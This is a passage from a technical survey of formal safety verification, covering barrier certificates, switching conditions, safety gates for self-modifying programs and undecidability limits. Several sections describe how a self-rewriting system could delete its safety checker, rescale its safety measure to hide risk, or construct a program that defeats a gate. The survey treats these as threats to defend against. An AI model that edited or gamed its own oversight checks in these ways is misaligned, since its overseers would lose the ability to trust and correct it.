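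Some of the problems are easy. In one, each step takes the state (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) to (−0.01x<sub>2</sub>, 0.01x<sub>1</sub>), which is a hundred times closer to the origin, and the certificate is x<sub>1</sub>² + x<sub>2</sub>² − 0.5. The ten systems Claude failed on were highly nonlinear, some with combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. In some cases Claude found no suitable function, and in others the solvers timed out.

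When a solver cannot handle a function such as the sine, the BarrierBench procedure may replace it with a polynomial approximation. The proof then applies only to the approximate system, unless someone also bounds the error. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises this practice and keeps the original conditions. If the solvers cannot settle a condition, a language model tries to prove it in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The model can write only the proof, not the statement being proved, and the procedure rejects proofs that contain gaps or unapproved axioms.

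In one example, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and a certificate whose boundary is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Solvers confirmed three of the four conditions. The fourth, that the system moves inward at every point on the circle, involves a cosine, and the only applicable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The language model's first two Lean proofs contained errors, but the third was correct and showed that the margin, 1 − x<sub>1</sub>² − x<sub>2</sub>², grows at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

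Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, some of which concern stability rather than safety. For 22 of the 81, solvers alone could not complete the proof. Only 25 of the 105 problems have five or more variables, and most of those are new or enlarged versions, because the team found only seven distinct ones in the literature. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write certificates as formulas.

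### Training on whole regions

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, combine the search and the check. They pass whole regions through the network, rather than single states, and compute a range that is certain to contain every value of B in each region. The training loss depends on the worst end of that range. To cover the boundary, where B is zero, they repeatedly split the state space, discard pieces where B cannot be zero and bound the rate of change of B in the rest. A loss of zero proves that all three conditions hold at every state.

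The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 systems with two to nine variables, with average times per system of 0.5 to 19 seconds. A sum-of-squares tool also succeeded in every run on linear systems with four, six and eight variables, but its time rose from 0.8 to 7.7 to 67.8 seconds. A propose-and-refute tool succeeded in only 70% of runs with six variables and 80% with eight.

The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. A network with a single linear layer never worked on a system with exponential terms. Deeper networks worked on that system but succeeded in only 30% to 90% of runs on the linear system with four variables.

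### Larger systems with special structure

Much larger systems can be certified if they are *monotone*, which means that raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. Some models of road traffic have this property, since more cars now never means fewer cars later. For a box-shaped region of states, the highest corner then leads to a next state at least as high as the one reached from any other point in the box. If B is monotone too, its value at that next state is an upper limit on its value one step after any state in the box. A finite number of simulator runs can therefore prove safety even if the system's equations are unknown.

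*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* applies this to systems made of monotone parts, even if the whole is not monotone. Each part gets its own function, and B is their sum. The connections between parts must be known, and a condition on them ensures that the parts' influences on one another cannot push B above zero. The method certified two systems with two variables each and simulated gene networks of 5 to 50 parts, each part with one variable. The largest network took 3,100 samples and 15 minutes. The paper does not give a success rate over repeated runs.

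The network of 50 parts is simpler than it sounds because all but the first part follow the same rule and share one learned function. A state also counts as unsafe only if all 50 variables are at 0.8 or above. It would be much harder to certify that no single part ever reaches 0.8.

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified the safety of a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Under mild assumptions about the boxes, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables. The method requires that the whole system be monotone and that every state above an unsafe one also be unsafe. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the resulting bounds may be too loose to prove safety.

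### From thousands of variables to billions

The model that edited itself in Zhang and Li's experiment has 27 billion weights. That is about two million times the number of variables in the oscillator network, and about three billion times the number in the largest system that set-based training certified. Even a quadratic B in 27 billion variables would have about 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> coefficients. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina note in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) that the networks in control systems are typically much smaller than those that process images or language.

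The weights count as state variables only if they change, though even a frozen network's size makes the law of motion harder to analyse. An agent that keeps its weights but rewrites its scaffold has code and text in its state, which an engineer would have to encode as numbers before using most of these methods. There is also no reason to expect self-modification to be monotone, since raising one weight may raise some outputs and lower others.

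*Abstraction* can bridge the gap by replacing the full state with a few summary quantities. It is sound only if the summary distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones and the simplified model includes every next summary that the real system could produce. A test score is a poor summary because two models that both score 76% may write different edits, one harmless and the other as damaging as the worst edit in Fan and colleagues' experiment. A simplified model that tracked only the score would have to allow for both edits, so no certificate could rule out a collapse.

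Composing a certificate from separate certificates for each part of the system could also help, if the parts influence one another through a few known channels. The connections would have to stay within the limits that the combined proof assumes. Language models may not meet these conditions because their layers exchange thousands of numbers at every step, and a system that rewrites its own code may also change which parts are connected.

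The third possibility is to certify only a small component, such as a gate or a filter on the system's actions, and treat the large model as an unknown disturbance. Prajna and Jadbabaie treated their unknown controller this way, and their proof did not depend on its size. The result covers the whole system only if the model cannot alter the component and every route to an unsafe state passes through that component.

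## Certifying a system that rewrites itself

A proof that one version of a program is safe covers only the steps the program takes while running that version. A self-modifying program also takes steps that replace one version with another, and a series of safe versions can lead to an unsafe state.

### Two safe rules that fail together

Suppose a program tracks two numbers, x and y, and can run either of two update rules. Rule A sends (x, y) to (2y, 0), and rule B sends it to (0, 2x). Both numbers start between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if either number is above 10 or below −10.

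Each rule is safe on its own. From (1, 1), rule A leads to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0), where the state stays, while rule B leads to (0, 2) and then to (0, 0). From any initial state, either rule used alone brings both numbers to zero within two steps, and neither number gets further than 2 from zero. But if the program starts at (1, 0) and alternates between the rules, beginning with B, it goes through (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0). The state grows fourfold every two steps and is unsafe after the fourth step.

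Both rules have valid certificates, with a critical level of 0:

V<sub>A</sub> = 10 − max(|x|, 2|y|) and V<sub>B</sub> = 10 − max(2|x|, |y|).

Each potential is at least 8 in every initial state and negative in every unsafe one. Rule A never lowers V<sub>A</sub>, and rule B never lowers V<sub>B</sub>. The alternating run looks like this:

| State | V<sub>A</sub> | V<sub>B</sub> | Rule for the next step |
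|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 8 | B |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 8 | A |
| (4, 0) | 6 | 2 | B |
| (0, 8) | −6 | 2 | A |
| (16, 0) | −6 | −22 | |

The potential drops only at the switches. The first step leaves V<sub>B</sub> at 8, but the program then changes to rule A, whose potential in the same state is 6. At the next two switches, the potential drops by 4 and then by 8.

Since the state includes the program's code, V<sub>A</sub> and V<sub>B</sub> are two parts of one function of the code and the numbers. Certifying each version separately checks every transition except those that change the code.

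### A condition at each switch

Prajna and Jadbabaie solved this problem for hybrid systems, which switch between modes. Their theorem gives each mode its own function B, which must satisfy the usual three conditions while the system is in that mode. A fourth condition requires that if the old mode's function is at most zero just before a switch, the new mode's function is at most zero just after it.

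In terms of potentials, a switch from a state at or above the old version's critical level must lead to a state at or above the new version's critical level. The alternating program violates this condition at (0, 8), where V<sub>B</sub> is 2 and V<sub>A</sub> is −6. A gate that enforced the condition would allow the first two switches and block the third. The program would then keep using rule B and move from (0, 8) to (0, 0).

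Engineers cannot find all the functions in advance for a program that writes new versions, but the proof is inductive, so each version can come with its own function when the program proposes it. A gate then has to check three things:

1. The new potential is below its critical level in every unsafe state.
2. No step of the new version leads from a state at or above that level to one below it.
3. The new version will start in a state at or above that level.

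The second check is the hardest. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves the related result that no universal procedure can certify improvements to unrestricted programs, so a sound gate will have to reject some safe versions. Rejection does no harm here because the program can keep running its current version, which already has a certificate.

The third check is easier than its counterpart in the theorem. Prajna and Jadbabaie verify a system before it runs, so they have to check every state in which a switch might occur. A gate that operates during the run has to check only the present state and any change the switch itself makes to it, such as a restart that erases the program's memory. If the world may change between the check and the switch, the gate has to cover every state that could arise in the meantime.

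### Handovers that lose a little

A new version may be worth adopting even if it starts with a slightly smaller margin. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a form of the switching condition that allows this:

B<sub>new</sub> ≤ σB<sub>old</sub>, where σ is a fixed number that is at least zero.

Since the margin is −B, the margin after the switch must be at least σ times the margin before it. With σ = 1, a switch may not reduce the margin. With σ = ½, it may reduce the margin by up to half. With σ = 0, the new margin only has to be at least zero.

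One can instead give each handover its own allowance. Let V<sub>k</sub> be the potential of version k, with a critical level of 0 for every version, and require that

V<sub>k+1</sub>(state after the switch) ≥ V<sub>k</sub>(state before the switch) − ε<sub>k</sub>.

If no version lowers its own potential while it runs, the rule for decrements also applies to handovers, so the system is safe if the handover losses ε<sub>0</sub> + ε<sub>1</sub> + … add up to at most the initial margin. Any losses between switches must be added to this sum. In the alternating program, the handover losses are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, which exceeds the initial margin of 8.

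Prajna and Jadbabaie also add up changes across switches in their theorem on accumulated disturbances, but they require that no switch cause a loss. Adding up changes this way needs a common scale, since a loss of 2 has to mean the same thing for every version.

A simpler version of the idea for software projects is to test each release against the same list of requirements. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system whose developers reran their original safety checks at each of six releases, and the core requirements held without modification. The formal part of that evidence is about a model of the safety-critical core, so it applies to the real code only if the code matches the model.

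### Keeping the measure and the checker out of reach

A program that can edit its own safety check could delete it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states this as a corollary about programs that can rewrite any part of their source. If the safety rule is in the source, some sequence of edits changes it, and an evaluator in the source cannot prevent this because the program can edit the evaluator too. Unconditional protection requires a boundary that the program cannot write to, such as separate hardware or an institution that controls the program from outside.

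The scale of V needs the same protection as the checker. Suppose the margin and the remaining allowance are both 6, and a rewrite divides V by 100. Unsafe states still have negative potential, so the rewrite passes the first check. But a step that really uses 1 unit of the allowance now appears to use 0.01, so the allowance of 6 seems to cover 600 steps instead of six. The handover condition would reveal the change, because the recorded margin falls from 6 to 0.06 at the switch. This works only if something outside the program compares the two numbers and keeps the record of the remaining allowance.

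For the same reason, the program must not control the definition of the unsafe set. Some current designs follow part of this rule. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a system called AHE excludes its verifier from the files it may edit, and another, L3M, requires someone other than the optimiser to control the specifications and evaluation criteria.

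A protected checker can still become unreliable as the system changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, describes a system called SEAR in which one saved verifier was wrong about 91% of the later trials it passed. The review recommends that no changeable component should both propose and judge a change, and that a revisable evaluator should be checked against a measure of success that the candidate cannot rewrite. It also notes that undoing a rewrite restores the program but not the physical world, so the gate has to limit a trial before it begins.

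### Finite risk and unlimited change

The safest gate rejects every proposed change, but then the system can't modify itself at all. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks when a gate can accept an unlimited number of changes while keeping the total risk finite.

At step n, a system proposes a change to its parameters. Let δ<sub>n</sub> be the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe, and TPR<sub>n</sub> (the "true positive rate") the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires both

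δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub> + … < ∞ and TPR<sub>1</sub> + TPR<sub>2</sub> + … = ∞.

Under the first condition, the system has a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change, by the earlier argument about separate risks. The second ensures that the expected number of accepted changes grows without limit if safe proposals keep coming. Scrivens calls this second sum utility, but it counts safe changes whether or not they improve anything.

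The two conditions conflict if the gate is a classifier using features whose values overlap for safe and unsafe changes. Suppose the gate measures one feature, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for safe changes and on 0 for unsafe ones. The best gate accepts a change if the feature exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1.28 lets through 10% of unsafe changes and 39% of safe ones. Raising it to 2.33 reduces these rates to 1% and 9%. At 4.75, the gate accepts one in a million unsafe changes, but only 87 in a million safe ones.

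For a wide range of overlapping distributions, Scrivens proves that

TPR<sub>n</sub> ≤ C δ<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup>,

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is below 1. The proof writes TPR<sub>n</sub> as the average, over unsafe changes, of a product. One factor is 1 if the gate accepts the change and 0 otherwise. The other is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such a change is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, separates the two factors. The likelihood ratio contributes C and the gate's decisions contribute δ<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup>.

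If the risks follow a *power law*, with δ<sub>n</sub> at most c/n<sup>p</sup> for some p above 1, then TPR<sub>n</sub> is at most a constant divided by n<sup>pβ</sup>. When very large likelihood ratios are rare enough, β can be chosen to make pβ greater than 1, so the sum of the TPR<sub>n</sub> is finite. In the bell-curve example with δ<sub>n</sub> = 1/(n + 1)², the gate would accept only about four safe changes on average, even if it ran forever and every proposal were safe.

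Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier can meet both conditions when the risks shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n). It does so in the bell-curve example, because TPR<sub>n</sub> exceeds δ<sub>n</sub> by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln n, which makes the second sum infinite. So the theorem rules out classifier gates only for particular risk schedules.

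### Eighty-seven changes in a million

A second theorem covers every schedule over a finite run. Suppose the δ<sub>n</sub> may add up to B over N steps. The safest use of this budget is also the most productive one for the classifier: it spends B/N at each step, since each further increase in δ<sub>n</sub> buys less than the one before. For the bell-curve example, Scrivens obtains these limits on the expected number of accepted safe changes, with B = 1:

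| Steps | Most safe changes a classifier can accept |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 |

Scrivens contrasts the last figure with about 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe, assuming it can prove this for half of all proposals. The limit of 87 for a million steps applies when the centres of the two bell curves are one standard deviation apart. It rises to about 2,950 at two standard deviations and about 40,000 at three.

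A gate can increase the separation by running more tests. If the tests' errors are independent, 23 tests with a separation of 1 each are enough to accept half of all safe changes while letting through only one unsafe change in a million, and 36 are enough for one in a billion. The limit of 87 therefore applies only to a gate whose evidence about each change is fixed. In practice, tests of the same program often miss the same faults, so their errors are not independent.

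### A ball around a safe version

Scrivens's alternative to the classifier is the *ball verifier*. It starts from parameters θ<sub>0</sub> that are safe with margin m, for example a robot controller that never comes closer than m to an obstacle in a fixed list of test scenarios. It also needs a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how strongly behaviour depends on the parameters: moving the parameters by a distance d may shift the robot's path by at most Ld. The gate accepts new parameters θ exactly when

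‖θ − θ<sub>0</sub>‖ < r, where r = m/L.

A change inside the ball shifts the path by less than L × m/L = m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle. The potential here is the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle across the scenarios, and the critical level is 0. If m and L are correct, the gate never accepts a change that is unsafe in those scenarios, but it guarantees nothing in others.

Scrivens concludes that gates should rely on verification rather than classification. But the ball verifier also accepts or rejects changes by a single feature, their distance from θ<sub>0</sub>. The theorem about classifiers does not apply to it because safe and unsafe changes do not overlap at distances below r. The important distinction is therefore whether a gate uses a region known to contain no unsafe changes, and the purpose of a certificate is to find such a region.

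The ball verifier satisfies both of Scrivens's conditions if proposals keep landing inside the ball with a constant probability. Satisfying them does not show that it allows open-ended improvement, because every version it accepts is within r of the original. A program that alternated forever between two nearly identical settings would also meet the conditions. In one experiment, an optimiser searched a single ball for better parameters for a small robot controller. Performance had improved by about 3% when the controller was 95% of the way to the edge of the ball.

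### Moving the centre

To move beyond the first ball, the system has to build a new one around one of its later versions, and the old measurements are not enough for this. If the new centre θ<sub>1</sub> is a distance d from θ<sub>0</sub>, the Lipschitz constant guarantees a margin of only m − Ld there, so the new radius is (m − Ld)/L = r − d. A ball of that radius around θ<sub>1</sub> lies entirely inside the first, so repeated re-centring in this way never reaches parameters that the first ball excluded.

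In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) therefore measures the margin again at every re-centring, by running the new controller through all the scenarios, and estimates a new Lipschitz constant. If the new version's margin is larger than it would be in the worst case, the next ball can extend beyond the last one. This inductive argument is sound if every measurement is sound. If each measurement has some probability of wrongly passing an unsafe version, those probabilities must have a finite sum, which is the same requirement as in the original problem but over fewer steps.

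The margin is also not guaranteed to last. Scrivens tested the procedure on a simulated two-jointed arm that must reach a target while avoiding two obstacle zones. Over ten balls, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005. The reward rose from −11.8 to −9.8 by the sixth ball and then stopped improving, because the optimiser had pushed the arm up against the constraint. A sound gate should behave this way when improvement and safety conflict, but it does mean that improvement is limited.

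Without the obstacle zones, the margin roughly doubled over ten balls and the radius grew tenfold. Scrivens remarks that improvement made the system safer, but in this version of the task a controller counted as safe if its average reward was at least −20, so raising the reward raised the margin by definition.

The gate also made errors in the version with obstacles, where it accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks during one of five repeated runs. A sound gate would have accepted none, so at least one of the estimates used to calculate the radius must have been wrong.

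### How the gates compared in experiments

The companion paper reports tests of 18 classifier gates on a controller with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot past three obstacles. All of them fail Scrivens's two conditions. A small neural network, trained once on 200 examples, accepted 37% of unsafe changes on average over 500 steps. Retraining such a network every 50 steps reduced the rate to 2%, but the network rejected every change after step 42. A deeper network classified all its training examples correctly and still accumulated a total δ of more than 50 in 200 steps.

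These results show that ordinary classifiers make poor gates for this task. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because most of the classifiers kept a fixed threshold. This made their error rates roughly constant, and a constant error rate adds up to an infinite total regardless of the overlap.

The comparison with the ball verifier is also uneven, because its successes came on much smaller changes. The classifiers were tested on random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, of which about 19% were safe. The ball verifier accepted none of the changes of that size. When Scrivens made the changes about 30 times smaller, it accepted all 500 without an error, but a gate that accepted every proposal would have done equally well. The ball verifier's main advantage was speed, since each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for the full simulation.

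The radius also becomes very small when L comes from a proof. For a controller with 17,408 parameters, L was estimated at 8.5 from samples, while the proven bound was 6,533. The proven radius was about 0.00003, nearly 800 times smaller than the estimated one.

For language models, Scrivens relies on estimates. The first paper applies the verifier to GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and allows changes only to an adapter of 147,456 numbers. A change counts as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays below twice its value after fine-tuning. That value was 16.3, so the margin was also about 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it.

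Scrivens describes this result as conditional on the estimate of L, which came from measuring perplexity after changes in 100 random directions and multiplying the steepest slope by five. Random directions are a poor guide to the steepest one, which a system that chooses its own edits might well find. In 147,456 dimensions, a random direction typically has only 1/384 of its length along any given line. If perplexity depended on one line alone, the steepest slope among 100 random directions would usually be less than a hundredth of the true maximum, and multiplying it by five would still leave the estimate too low.

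The formula did not determine the radius in this experiment either. With L = 0.168, m/L is about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at half the size of the adapter's parameters, which gave 2.53. Perplexity hardly changed inside the ball, where the smallest remaining margin was 16.26. So the test shows that small random changes to GPT-2 are harmless by this definition, but it does not show that the radius is right.

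The companion paper also trains an adapter of about 1.26 million parameters for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion weights. Of the 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball and needed no further checks. Each of the other 42 left the ball, so the model had to pass a safety test of ten adversarial prompts before the ball was given a new centre. The model passed every test and ended 234 ball radii from where it started.

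With a stricter test of 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and was unsafe at the end, with a score of 0.98. This could not have happened if every accepted version had been inside a valid ball around a version that passed. Part of the reason may be that Scrivens computed the radius from a margin of 1.0, the full score, although a score of 0.98 already counted as a failure. A margin measured to the failure threshold would have been at most 0.02, and the radius at most a fiftieth as large.

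### Three other limits

Other proposals for self-improving systems also fit the pattern of a potential and a critical level, although they measure quite different things:

| Design | Potential | Critical level | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity cap | Minus the capacity of the predictors the agent can reach | Minus the largest capacity allowed | The data distribution is fixed, and the cap covers all reachable predictors together |
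| Capability ceiling | Minus the system's score on a set of benchmarks | Minus the highest score allowed | The benchmarks measure capability, and operators can stop its growth |
| Error budget | The part of the budget not yet spent | 0 | The statistical tests remain valid when the agent's own edits change its tasks |

The capacity cap comes from *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, in which Wang and colleagues ask when an agent that redesigns itself can still learn from data. They measure the capacity of a family of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules that classify points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most d has capacity d + 1. An agent that keeps raising the degree can fit its existing data more closely but eventually lose any assurance that it will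 predict new data well.

Wang and colleagues prove that learning from any fixed distribution remains possible if and only if the set of all predictors the agent could ever reach has bounded capacity. Their gate accepts an edit if it improves the score on separate validation data by at least τ and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

The words "taken together" matter for the same reason the condition at each switch does. A family with a single predictor has capacity zero. If an agent can move through an endless series of such families, each one stays within the cap, but their union may contain every possible predictor. Wang and colleagues therefore state that a limit on each family does not count as a limit on the union.

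Like the gate that Cai and colleagues analyse, this one can accept only a limited number of edits on fixed data. If τ = 0.01, it can accept at most 100 on one validation sample. This limit does not establish whether capacity has much to do with safety.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a limit on capability, I, which it defines as a weighted combination of benchmark results. It lists among its contributions barrier certificates that keep I below a fixed ceiling. The controls would include caps on electrical power, limits on computing jobs and evaluation gates. But the paper omits the design of the certificates "for brevity".

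It does prove a weaker property, that capability I does not become infinite in a finite time. The theorems assume that I grows at a rate of at most a(I), where the integral of 1/a(I) from the present level to infinity is infinite. If I starts at 1 and grows at the rate a(I) = I, it equals e<sup>t</sup>, which stays finite but passes a ceiling of 10 at t = 2.3 and every higher ceiling later. If dI/dt = I² instead, I becomes infinite at t = 1, and the theorems correctly exclude this case.

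A constant power cap limits how fast capability I grows, but not the level it can eventually reach. Even if a(I) is always 1, capability can rise by one unit per unit of time forever. A barrier condition for the ceiling would have to require growth to stop there, for example by limiting dI/dt to a multiple of the remaining margin. The operators would then need up-to-date measurements of I and controls strong enough to enforce that limit.

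The error budget is part of SEA, an architecture that Sengupta designed at JPMorgan Chase and describes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026). A frozen language model does the work. The agent may adjust a small component that chooses between written strategies and may edit its scaffold. The controller that approves changes is outside the part of the system that produces answers.

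To judge an edit to the scaffold, SEA's gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain in reward. It subtracts a correction for the chance that the edit will change the tasks the agent meets, and accepts the edit if the result is above a small negative tolerance. The kth test may use up

δ<sub>0</sub>/(Z k log²(k + 1))

of the total error budget δ<sub>0</sub>, where the constant Z makes the shares add up to the whole. This has the same shape as the schedule that Scrivens exempts from the theorem about classifiers. The thousandth test still gets about six millionths of the budget, roughly ten times its share under a schedule proportional to 1/k².

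SEA takes this kind of gate from *SGM* (2025), the "Statistical Gödel Machine", in which the budget limits the probability of ever accepting a change that fails to improve a specified objective. According to Sengupta, the separate statistical results are established, but nobody has proved that they remain valid in combination when the agent proposes its own edits. The correction also requires a known limit on how strongly an edit can affect future tasks. SEA's live tests on 52 software problems omitted this gate because it took too long, so the improvements in those tests are not evidence that the gate works.

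Even if all the statistics are valid, the budget limits only errors of judgement. The tolerance lets each accepted edit reduce the expected reward slightly, and nothing limits the total reduction. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so with a tolerance of 0.01, a hundred accepted edits could take an agent from the highest possible reward to the lowest without any statistical error.

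## What undecidability and self-reference rule out

A gate has to judge programs, but logicians showed in the twentieth century that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, including whether a program is safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends this result to self-modification and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. The theorems behind this conclusion apply to gates that must judge every possible rewrite correctly, but a certificate method doesn't require a gate to do that.

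### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. It follows that no checker can always tell whether a program will ever overfill the ten-litre tank. If such a checker existed, an engineer could use it to find out whether any program M stops, by writing a new program that simulates M and then, if the simulation ends, pours twenty litres into the tank. The new program overfills the tank exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

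In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised this argument to every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that, for any such property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. The self-improving research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) relies on this kind of check. Its fixed core rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the core's own files. Comparing bytes always gives an answer, but it doesn't show that the rest of the code is safe.

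Real computers have finite memory, so an exhaustive search could in principle decide whether a particular one is safe. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the search may take impossibly long. A theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot also implies that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds on every finite configuration, which matters if a system might move to hardware of any size.

### Predicting the next version

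Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed rule Φ that turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). The theorem is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program x whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time. One condition is that programs that behave identically have successors under Φ that behave identically. Whether Φ preserves a program's status as safe or unsafe then depends only on the program's behaviour. The other conditions ensure that some programs keep their status and others don't. The program that never produces any output must be unsafe both before and after the rewrite, and at least one safe program must have an unsafe successor.

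These conditions are restrictive. Two self-modifying programs may behave identically now but contain different instructions for their next rewrite, and the first condition excludes such pairs. Counting inaction as unsafe is also odd, since a program that never opens the valve can't overfill a tank.

An operator usually has a narrower question: given that the current version is safe, will the next one be too? Gumbau Mezquita's corollary that no algorithm can answer this doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ removes the program's response to every input except 0. No safe program then has a safe successor, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" answers the operator's question correctly.

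A version of the corollary is valid under different conditions. Suppose that doing nothing is safe and stays safe, and that some safe program q has an unsafe successor. For any program M, an engineer can write a program that simulates M and then behaves like q if M stops. This program is itself safe whether or not M stops. Its successor is unsafe if M stops, because the program then computes the same thing as q, and safe if M never stops, because the program then does nothing. A method that could always predict whether a safe program's successor will be safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

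### A program built to contradict the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* considers a gate that compares a current program with a proposed replacement. The gate is *sound* if it never accepts a bad change and *complete* if it never rejects a good one. In the paper's simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A change is good if it raises the score. By the paper's theorem, no gate that always reaches a verdict can be both sound and complete.

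To prove this, let p be a program that outputs 0. The program q contains a copy of the gate and can use its own source code, which is possible by a standard result called Kleene's recursion theorem. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, and then does the following:

- If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate has accepted a bad change.
- If the gate rejects, q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate has rejected a good change.

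This result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as the paper acknowledges, but the proof adds an explicit example of a program, q, that exploits the gate. Randomness doesn't help if the gate must be right with probability at least two thirds on every proposal, because a deterministic program could then try every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the probability of acceptance and reach a reliable verdict, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop a proposer from writing q, but the gate would still be wrong about q if someone wrote it. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a human.

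The construction depends on q having time to run the whole gate. If the score counts only what a program does in its first T steps, and the gate takes longer than that, q can't finish in time and scores 0 whatever the gate decides. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that, under this time-limited score, exhaustively testing a finite list of proposals never picks a bad one and always finds a good one if the list contains any.

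But that score can mislead. Suppose an agent solves 20 tasks correctly but too slowly for any of them to count. Each of ten updates speeds up one task enough to count and breaks another. The measured score rises from 0 to 10 while the true score falls from 20 to 10, and the gate accepts every update.

### Why soundness is enough

A safety certificate requires only that the gate never accept an unsafe change. If a version of q overfills the tank when the gate accepts it and does nothing when the gate rejects it, a sound gate rejects it. The rejection is mistaken in a sense, because the rejected program does no harm, but the mistake doesn't affect safety.

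To be useful as well as sound, a gate needs a way to recognise safe changes. It can require each proposed change to come with a proof that the change is safe. This idea comes from *proof-carrying code*, a computer security technique in which a machine runs outside software only after checking a proof that the software obeys the machine's safety policy.

As with certificates, checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A simple program can check the list and will always determine whether the proof is valid. A program that searches for a proof by trying every possible list will eventually find one if it exists, but will run forever if none does. The proposer does this search, not the gate.

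Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design from 2003, applies the same principle to improvement. It rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could list every change the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list every real improvement. Proving that q improves on p may require proving that p runs forever without producing an output, and for any given proof system, some true statements of that kind have no proof. The same applies to safety, since a program that simulates M and overfills the tank if M stops is safe exactly when M runs forever.

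How much this limits the system depends on which safe changes the gate rejects for lack of a proof. The system chooses what to propose, so it can write each new version in a form that makes the proof easy, for example by putting an explicit limit on every loop. It doesn't need to propose a program whose safety depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics. Some useful designs may still be too complicated for anyone to prove safe, and the theorems don't show how common such designs are.

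Proof-carrying changes also avoid the regress in another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on. This is true of a supervisor that has to work out unaided whether the system is safe. But a proof checker can be a small, fixed program that people verify once, even if the system that writes the proofs is far more capable than they are. Gumbau Mezquita accepts proof-carrying code as a method of containment but counts it as a sacrifice, because it gives up some generality, speed or exactness.

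### Must a certified system stop changing?

A system can keep changing and still have a lasting certificate. The original tank program can go on halving its constant forever, so each version computes something different from the last, yet the condition x + 2a ≤ 8 proves that it never overfills the tank. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs, but someone may still find a proof for one program, or for a large family of programs designed to make proofs possible.

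Whether a system counts as changing depends partly on how we describe it. A self-modifying program follows a fixed law if we treat its code as part of its state. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves a version of this, in which one fixed program can simulate any number of revisions, including revisions to the method of improvement. A proof about the fixed program therefore also applies to the changing system.

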